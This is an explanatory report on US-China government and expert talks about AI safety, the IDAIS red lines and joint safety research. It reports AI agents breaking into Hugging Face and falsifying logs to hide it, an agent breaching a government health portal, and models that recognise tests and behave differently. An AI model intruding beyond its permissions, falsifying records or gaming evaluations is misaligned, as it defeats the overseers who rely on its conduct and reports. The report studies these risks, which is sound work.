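# US-China talks on AI and the path from joint safety research to agreed limits on extreme harms

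## What the two governments are trying to agree, and through whom

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2019, people from both countries have met to discuss the harm AI could do to either country. Scientists and former officials held nearly all of these talks until late 2023, when the governments took up the subject. In 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

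The results so far are modest. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Leaders of both countries have also said that humans should stay in control of AI. The governments have not published a joint text that limits what their companies may build. It is unclear whether such talks can lead to agreed limits on extreme harm, meaning damage on the scale of mass casualties, the failure of critical infrastructure (power grids, hospitals, payment systems) or the loss of human control over AI systems.

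### Why an accident in one country concerns the other

The clearest cases so far involve AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own and have access to other computers. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents falsified logs in a way that would have hidden it, according to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither episode came near extreme harm, but both involved some loss of human control, and the Australian one crossed a border. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American company's software and would have had no quick way to learn whether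 anyone in Washington had ordered it.

A cyberattack could do far more damage. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Washington think tank Brookings, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Such an attack might also be deliberate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He offered this as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, so he was partly arguing about competition.

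Minutes matter most when an incident could lead to military escalation. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a network that carries nuclear warning data. The officers on duty cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether it is an accident or the start of an attack. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

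Biological misuse, the remaining danger, is still hypothetical. A small group in one country could use a model to make a pathogen that it lacks the expertise to make alone, and if the pathogen spread easily between people, borders would not contain it. Covid-19, whatever its origin, shows how quickly a disease can cross them. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases in December 2019, and the United States confirmed its first case the following month. Bessent has named the spread of biological and cyber weapons capabilities to non-state actors, along with uncontrollable agents, as possible subjects for the new dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

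Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction affects what governments can usefully promise each other. A government has good reason to send a warning if its laboratory has lost control of an agent or if it uncovers a terrorist plot, but not if it has launched an attack itself.

### From talk to norm

What the talks might eventually produce is a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. States may or may not write a norm down or make it legally binding. The expectation that nobody uses nuclear weapons in war is one example, and it has force even though no nuclear power has signed a general ban on their use. For AI, the way from a first conversation to a norm has roughly these steps:

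1. Shared vocabulary: both sides mean the same thing by words such as "incident" or "human control".
2. A shared view of a risk: officials in both capitals accept that a particular thing could go wrong and that it would hurt them too. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that this "risk conversation" was the low-hanging fruit in the short term.
3. A political statement: leaders declare a principle in public. The statement binds nobody in law, though officials can appeal to it afterwards.
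4. A specified commitment: the parties say who must do what, when, and with which systems. For the incident channel, the consultant Paul Triolo expects that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how grave an incident must be before one notifies the other.
5. Checking, or verification: each party has some means of finding out whether the other is keeping its word.
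6. Adoption by other states: countries that took no part in the bargain come to expect the same behaviour of themselves and of others.

The steps need not come in this order. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents before defining an incident. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The principle of human control is also a political statement without a shared published definition. A multilateral statement can also come before bilateral talks. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI by 28 countries and the European Union, six months before their governments held their first bilateral talks on AI.

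The leaders have already made political statements with little government-backed joint research before them, so such research was not necessary for that step. This qualifies the common hope that joint safety research will come first and high-level agreement will grow out of it. Research could well supply a vocabulary and a shared view of a risk, and later the methods for checking, and it may still be necessary for the harder steps.

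One step does not guarantee the next. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. Sisson was a little more hopeful. She expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be built on.

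### Kinds of talks, readouts and the term "super intelligence"

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, serving officials speak for their governments. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held such talks in New York on 20 September 2026, where the two sides discussed trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scientists, former officials or company staff who do not speak for their governments. They can therefore suggest ideas without committing anyone, but cannot promise results. Track 1.5 adds serving officials who attend in a private capacity, so a government can hear a proposal early without having to answer it.

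Outsiders learn about official talks mostly from readouts, the summaries each government publishes of a meeting. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two readouts of the May summit and found that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. Washington promoted deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. A point that appears in only one readout is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Sometimes only one readout is available. China published its summary promptly after the Shenzhen meeting, but the White House had not yet released its own when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

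The two governments use different names for the new dialogue. In its September fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

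"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump says he prefers it because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The name is misleading because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something much narrower, a system that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The administration's term also covers ordinary software. Even the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency that deals with hazardous household goods, has an "SI strategy", as MeriTalk reported in *CPSC Names Beth Puchek Chief AI Officer*. A reader who doesn't know this might think the SI Dialogue concerns only machines far beyond today's, and a government that wanted to escape a commitment on "SI" could later claim to have understood it that way.

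Most of what the dialogue could yield soon would be confidence-building measures, steps such as notification or information exchange that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what a state may build. The incident channel is one. Another would be an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected such an exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Confidence-building measures are easier to agree because they require no new guardrails, but for the same reason they leave the dangerous capability unchanged and can only help the two governments understand an accident sooner.

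### The American side

Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, is the lead American official on relations with China, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint, and He Lifeng has been his counterpart in creating the AI dialogue. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote after the May summit, citing Reuters, that both countries' trade negotiators are now the main coordinators on AI issues, whereas the earlier round of talks had followed diplomatic and scientific lines. The researchers saw this as practical because the trade teams already meet often and their channel is fairly stable. They also expected the talks to lean towards trade-related matters. Because the same officials handle tariffs, chips and AI safety, they may be tempted to trade concessions on one for gains on another.

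Several people in the White House work on AI policy, including Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

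The Commerce Department administers export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving access to technology abroad. For China, these mainly concern advanced AI chips. Howard Lutnick still headed the department on 3 December 2026 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). According to the Bloomberg report, the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which leads the talks with China, directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November rule against Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

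Commerce also houses the government's small unit for testing advanced AI models, the obvious choice if China wants a technical partner in the American government. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He still held both posts in November, and the center has no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP, on condition of anonymity, that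 the center's connection to the White House was growing and that staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office there.

### The Chinese side

As a vice premier, He Lifeng works above the level of any single ministry. The foreign ministry, under Wang Yi, publicly announces and explains what the leaders have agreed. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo has since called the dialogue an "important pathway" while arguing that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Beijing is therefore pursuing the bilateral talks alongside a wider diplomatic aim that Washington may not share.

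Two other bodies matter for the technical side. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the Chinese public, so it would be a natural body to require companies to report incidents. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes, represents China in exchanges with the safety institutes of other countries. It has no regulatory powers, so it can discuss a test or a standard with foreigners but cannot impose one on a Chinese company.

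### The laboratories

Private companies own the systems. The main US developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Neither government can recall such a model after its release, whatever the two have agreed. In both countries, a company's staff will often know of an accident before any official does.

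### Dates, 2019 to November 2026

- October 2019: The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing begin an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security.
- 1 November 2023: The United States and China sign the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain.
- 15 November 2023: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet at Woodside, California, and agree to government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first of these talks in Geneva.
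- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: The China AI Safety and Development Association makes its international debut in Paris.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold a government dialogue on AI.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in New York.
- 24 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.
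- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department tightens controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for AI that "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

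## Unofficial dialogue between scientists, companies and former officials

Americans and Chinese without government posts had been discussing AI and national security for four years when Biden and Xi took up the subject at Woodside in November 2023. Such talks suit the early steps towards a norm, when the two sides need to agree on terms and form a shared view of a risk. It is hard to establish whether governments act on what they hear from these talks.

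### From invitation to joint text

Unofficial dialogues need a convener acceptable to both sides to invite participants and raise money. Conveners are usually universities, think tanks or professional mediators, and private foundations often provide the funding. For example, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The two teams meet in neutral countries so that neither has to host.

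Conveners look for participants who know the subject and can get officials to listen. A former official can judge which ideas a ministry might accept and knows whom to call afterwards. While the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, members of a separate unofficial series met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants as influential experts with close government ties.

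The talks take place behind closed doors, often under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The hosts of a July 2025 workshop in Shanghai on AI crises chose this rule, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). It protects people who admit doubts about their own country's policy. Governments also keep "total deniability", said David Edelman, an MIT researcher and former official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). But governments may want to hide how well their AI can attack computers, according to IAPS's *Topics for track IIs*, and an expert who talks too freely could still reveal it.

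Some groups end their talks with a statement that everyone signs. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists discuss the risks, then write down what they agree on and present it to policymakers. The signatures show unity, but wording that everyone can sign is often vague. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have instead published their definitions side by side, so readers can see where they disagree.

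Officials may receive the results of these dialogues in a meeting, from a former colleague or through the press just before a summit. Edelman said that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies" and rely on outsiders to do that work. Officials can then use some of the ideas or none of them.

### Brookings and Tsinghua, since 2019

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held 14 rounds of talks between October 2019 and June 2026, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues reported in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They met by video during the pandemic, and each side has kept a consistent team, according to Brookings (2025).

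Some of the work has involved scenario exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and explain how each side would interpret it. For example, if a software failure sent a drone across a border, its owner might see a malfunction and the neighbour a deliberate probe. An exercise can reveal this difference before a real incident occurs.

Early on, the participants found that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms and so could not tell exactly what the other side meant. In August 2024 they published a glossary. It consists of parallel lists, one by American and one by Chinese experts, as Brookings explained when it published them, although China Daily described the glossary as "shared". Dong Ting of Tsinghua told China Daily that the point was to understand "why we define things differently". Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official on the American team, called the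 glossary a key outcome of the dialogue.

The work is slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Governments that want to run an incident channel will have to define "incident" through a similar process, and their definition will have consequences that the glossary's do not.

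Members of both delegations have also written together, for instance in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, to which Sisson contributed. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, described progress over the seven years as "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the talks would suddenly become more productive.

In April 2024, shortly before the first official talks, Hass and Kahl published the dialogue's areas of consensus and suggested subjects the officials could discuss. Hass has since called the official talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The governments had failed to prepare a common agenda even though the experts had suggested one, so the experts' work was evidently no substitute for diplomatic preparation.

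The dialogue has stayed active in 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote that the two countries could strengthen communication about major AI incidents and support joint discussions on safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and suggested that work on the definitions start in unofficial talks. Xiao and Edelman presented the dialogue together at a United Nations conference in Geneva in the summer. Edelman reported that Chinese participants, like Americans, worried about terrorists and other non-state actors using AI for biological or cyber attacks. He wasn't sure Trump and Xi could discuss anything as sensitive as bioterrorism.

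### Company staff in Geneva, 2023

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that leading North American AI companies had met Chinese experts in secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023, with people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. They discussed AI's risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

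The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the talks. Accounts differ on the governments' role. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand, while Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) reported government support. Both accounts rely on the same unnamed negotiator, and the claim that officials were briefed is the more cautious one. In either case, the governments knew about the meetings, which were not public knowledge at the time.

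The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in the talks, and Google DeepMind knew of them but stayed away. Staff from American companies were therefore talking mostly to Chinese academics, who could explain how Chinese researchers saw a risk but could not promise anything on behalf of Chinese companies. Given these absences, it is strange that one participant told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards on AI safety without an agreement between "this group of actors".

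Firstpost also reported that proposals from the talks contributed to discussions at the UN Security Council in July 2023 and at Britain's AI summit that November. The companies and Tsinghua declined to comment. Because the talks were secret and the witnesses anonymous, outsiders have no text of the proposals to compare with what governments later said.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

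The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the series. Unlike the Geneva talks, IDAIS has produced a public statement at every meeting, so readers can follow how the group's demands have changed.

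Nineteen people signed the statement from Ditchley Park, near Oxford, which CHAI published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) the day before the British summit. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They also proposed red lines, but did not yet say where these should run. If a system crossed one, it and all its copies would have to be shut down immediately, which looks nearly impossible for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

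At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the group drew the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

1. Copying and self-improvement: a system must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and helped. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
2. Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
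3. Help with weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

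The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a developer could breach them just by building a system that could do these things, while the line on power seeking forbids conduct. The deception line also helps keep tests for the other lines reliable, since a system that can deceive its examiners could pass tests it should fail. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" would need measurable thresholds before a regulator could apply them.

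To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed that countries register powerful models and adopt matching rules. An international audit would check the rules, and a country that failed it would lose access to global markets. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" on the lines. ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu signed, but nobody signed as an employee of a leading American AI company.

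In Venice in September 2024, the group proposed that states prepare for emergencies by first giving their own authorities the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then draw up a global contingency plan. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopted minimum precautions, including incident reporting and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance). Developers would have to make a safety case, a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before releasing a model above set thresholds.

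Verification was the other main addition. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) said new international funds should pay for methods that let a state check a developer's test results without exposing private information. Later, states could use such methods on one another, for instance to confirm a declaration about a large training run. The signatories listed independent audits, software that records what was done and mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, a state that kept to a red line would have to trust that its rival was doing the same.

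The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future. This time the scientists wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They again called for red lines, adding that others must be able to verify them, and asked for research into systems that are safe by design. They then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

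The group held its fifth meeting in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement, reproduced in English and Chinese in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), is more about people misusing AI than about systems escaping control. The scientists expected non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought biological misuse would soon follow. They said the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate.

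The scientists' requests had also become more practical. They asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them in a legal compact. For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, while admitting that this would give only temporary protection. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Governments could adopt most of these measures even if they disagree about whether AI might one day seek power.

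### Whether governments listened

People close to these talks say that they have mattered. After the Venice meeting, Zhang said that governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy and regulation, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The organisers reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that statements from unofficial dialogues had informed official negotiations. However, Zhang and the organisers have an interest in showing that the talks matter, and officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything.

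Another way to look for influence is to compare texts and dates. The Chinese statements below come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo of encouraging remarks by Chinese leaders and experts, and from Concordia AI's summary of a "Global AI Governance Action Plan" that the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued in July 2025.

| Idea | Experts' version | Official version |
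|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous system | Ditchley, October 2023: rapid and safe shutdown | July 2023: China's UN ambassador wants mankind able to "press the stop button" |
| Emergency response | Venice, September 2024: a global contingency plan | July 2025: the action plan; July 2026: Xi asks for early warning and emergency response systems |
| Mutual recognition | Venice, September 2024: states recognise each other's safety frameworks | July 2025: platforms for mutually recognised safety testing |
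| Sharing information on threats | London, April 2026: exchange of signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks | July 2025: a global framework for sharing threat information |
| Dangerous abilities reaching non-state actors | London, April 2026: the main subject | Autumn 2026: Bessent names it as a possible subject for the new dialogue |

The ambassador spoke three months before IDAIS first met, and the action plan included threat information before the London scientists did, so the statements cannot have caused the official wording in those two cases. The Venice ideas did come before the official wording, but emergency response and mutual recognition are common government terms that officials could easily have found elsewhere. By the time Bessent spoke, the break-in at Hugging Face had given Washington its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks.

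Human control of nuclear weapons is perhaps the best candidate for a case where unofficial dialogue influenced official policy. In *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, Brookings lists agreement on the principle's importance among the contributions of its dialogue with Tsinghua, and Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima in November 2024. But the Biden administration had already adopted it for American forces in 2022. The experts may have helped to show that Beijing could accept it, which would be a real contribution but a smaller one than originating the idea.

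The statements may also matter less than the people who sign them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed at Ditchley, had already briefed the UN Security Council on AI that July. Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan, another regular signatory, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has government support. Such advisers can bring an idea to Beijing whether or not a joint statement contains it. On the eve of the 2025 World AI Conference, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who had also signed in Shanghai, met the city's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI pointed out that the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

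The link between these dialogues and practice is a little clearer at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. The framework overlaps heavily with the Beijing and Venice statements, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. The order of events still leaves the influence uncertain, because the laboratory's director had proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing statement but before the Venice one. The framework is also evidence only of what a laboratory does, and a government might ignore the same ideas.

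Better evidence that the dialogues influenced policy would be a dated draft in which officials copied a passage, or an official's account of changing position after a meeting. It would also help to find an unusual detail from the dialogues in a government document. For example, IDAIS has asked since 2023 for a third of AI research spending to go to safety, a figure that officials would be unlikely to choose independently. The 2025 action plan includes a call for more investment in safety research, but Concordia AI's summary gives no share. Based on the public record, it is plausible that the dialogues influenced officials' vocabulary and choice of subjects, especially in China, but there is no proof that they influenced a specific government decision.

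### Doubts about the participants and their promises

Some critics doubt that Chinese participants speak for themselves. Tsinghua is a state university, and Fu Ying, who has signed three IDAIS statements, is a former vice foreign minister. Two of the Shanghai signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on AI policy. But their closeness to power also makes them worth talking to, and the Americans with "close government ties" attend for the same reason. Some have gone further than their government, as Zeng did when he told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Still, a participant who cannot safely criticise official policy at home may not be able to tell foreigners where it is weak.

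Others object that the statements bind nobody. In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents carried out an intrusion of the general kind that the fourth red line was meant to rule out, although no serious financial losses were reported. The Beijing text had not obliged any company to prevent it. Edelman answers that unofficial talks exist to explore ideas and that governments decide which to adopt. That is fair, but it also means that a long list of signatures is weak evidence of what will happen in a laboratory.

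The circle of participants is also small. According to the organisers' lists, 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement, and six had signed all four. The Berggruen Institute has supported both the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the Venice meeting. People who have argued over definitions for years don't have to start again at each meeting, and they can more easily ask awkward questions of colleagues they know. But such a small circle can also make agreement look wider than it is, because people who think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to come.

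## Joint safety research between rivals

Experts who sign a joint statement share little except their opinions, but those who do joint research may have to show each other their methods, their data or even a working model. Governments fear that this could help the other side build a stronger system or attack an existing one. The fear is reasonable for some research topics, but others carry hardly any risk.

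### What rivals can study together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to sort the safer subjects from the riskier ones. They looked for four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model behave better, but it also makes it more useful.
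- It could help the rival in particular, which matters most to the side that is ahead.
- It could expose secrets. Researchers who want to estimate the damage from an AI-driven cyberattack may need to know the weak points of a country's networks.
- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against these dangers.

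| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

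Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of checks before release. They carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The remaining risk is that a government bends a standard to suit its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have sometimes done this, but regard it as the exception.

Verification research is also fairly well suited to cooperation between rivals. It is meant to confirm claims developers have already made, such as how much computing power they used, so the partners can agree beforehand on what to reveal. Work on chips is more sensitive because it may require detailed knowledge of a country's hardware.

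Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. Britain and Singapore have each published software for testing AI models, and a rival gains little from using it. A shared computing cluster is riskier because one partner could use it to train a dangerous model, although the other might notice.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. A good tester has to bring out the model's best performance, but the techniques for doing this can also make the model more useful. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

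Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols were the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. Their risk ratings are judgements, and none is worse than moderate, partly because the researchers assumed that partners can avoid the most sensitive topics. They also did not compare the benefits. Protocols are safe because they contain little that is new, so a government that considered only the risks would choose the research that taught it the least.

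### Testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon

A single project can contain both harmless and dangerous parts. Tests for biological misuse are an urgent example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of such misuse from their models. Other developers were close to releasing open-weight models of similar ability.

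An American and a Chinese institute could use an uplift study as a common test. Such a study compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. The researchers would choose a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a pathogen. They would randomly assign people with similar training to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use the model. If 10 of 50 people succeeded without the model and 25 of 50 with it (invented numbers), the model would have raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. The institutes would need to decide in advance how large a rise was unacceptable.

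They could do much of this openly:

| Part of the test | What the institutes could share | What each should keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The skills it covers; harmless practice tasks | Questions and answers about making real pathogens |
| Participants | Their number and training; what each group may use | Their identities |
| Model | Its version and tools; whether its safeguards were on | Its weights (trained parameters) |
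| Getting the best performance | Time and number of attempts allowed | Prompts or extra training that bring out dangerous abilities |
| Result | Whether the model crossed the agreed threshold | Which steps it helped with; which safeguards failed, and how |

A common reporting format would make the shared parts comparable. Bengio and colleagues say an evaluation report should record the version of the system, its environment, the task, the method used to draw out its abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real danger. With this information, a scientist in Beijing could judge an American result without seeing any hazardous questions.

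It is safer to share a verdict than a precise score, as suggested in the table. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a team trying to build a dangerous ability could use a good measure of that ability to track its own progress.

However, if each institute keeps its questions private, neither can tell whether the other's questions are hard enough. One remedy is a double-blind test, in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the questions. Early versions of the technology exist, but engineers have yet to build systems that both sides would accept, and each side might suspect a backdoor in the other's equipment. An easier option would be for the institutes to run their private tests on the same few open-weight models and compare the verdicts. Matching verdicts on several models would be decent evidence that the tests were about equally strict.

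Even an honest verdict of "below the threshold" can be wrong. Testers see only the behaviour they manage to provoke, so they tend to underestimate the worst a model could do. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently. The testing company Apollo Research noticed so much of this in one of Anthropic's models that it did not consider its results reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Before relying on a foreign partner's verdict, an institute would therefore want to know what precautions the partner had taken.

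### What American and Chinese researchers have done together

American and Chinese scientists have worked together on AI for years without waiting for a government plan. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2022, report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed in front, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The safety figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cannot show whether the government talks or the growing rivalry changed the pattern.

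Officials also fear that co-authored research will produce general advances in AI that help companies in the rival country. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that lets researchers train neural networks with many more layers. This was a great advance, and companies in both countries could build on it. A safety project that produced a similar breakthrough would have failed the first of the four risk tests, however useful the result.

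The best-known joint documents on safety research come from Singapore. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to discuss which problems scientists should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the results into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and controlling it after release. It also describes "areas of mutual interest", where even competitors would gain by sharing. Its first example is the risk threshold, a measurable level of danger at which a developer has to act. It compares such sharing to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information.

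The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with researchers from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

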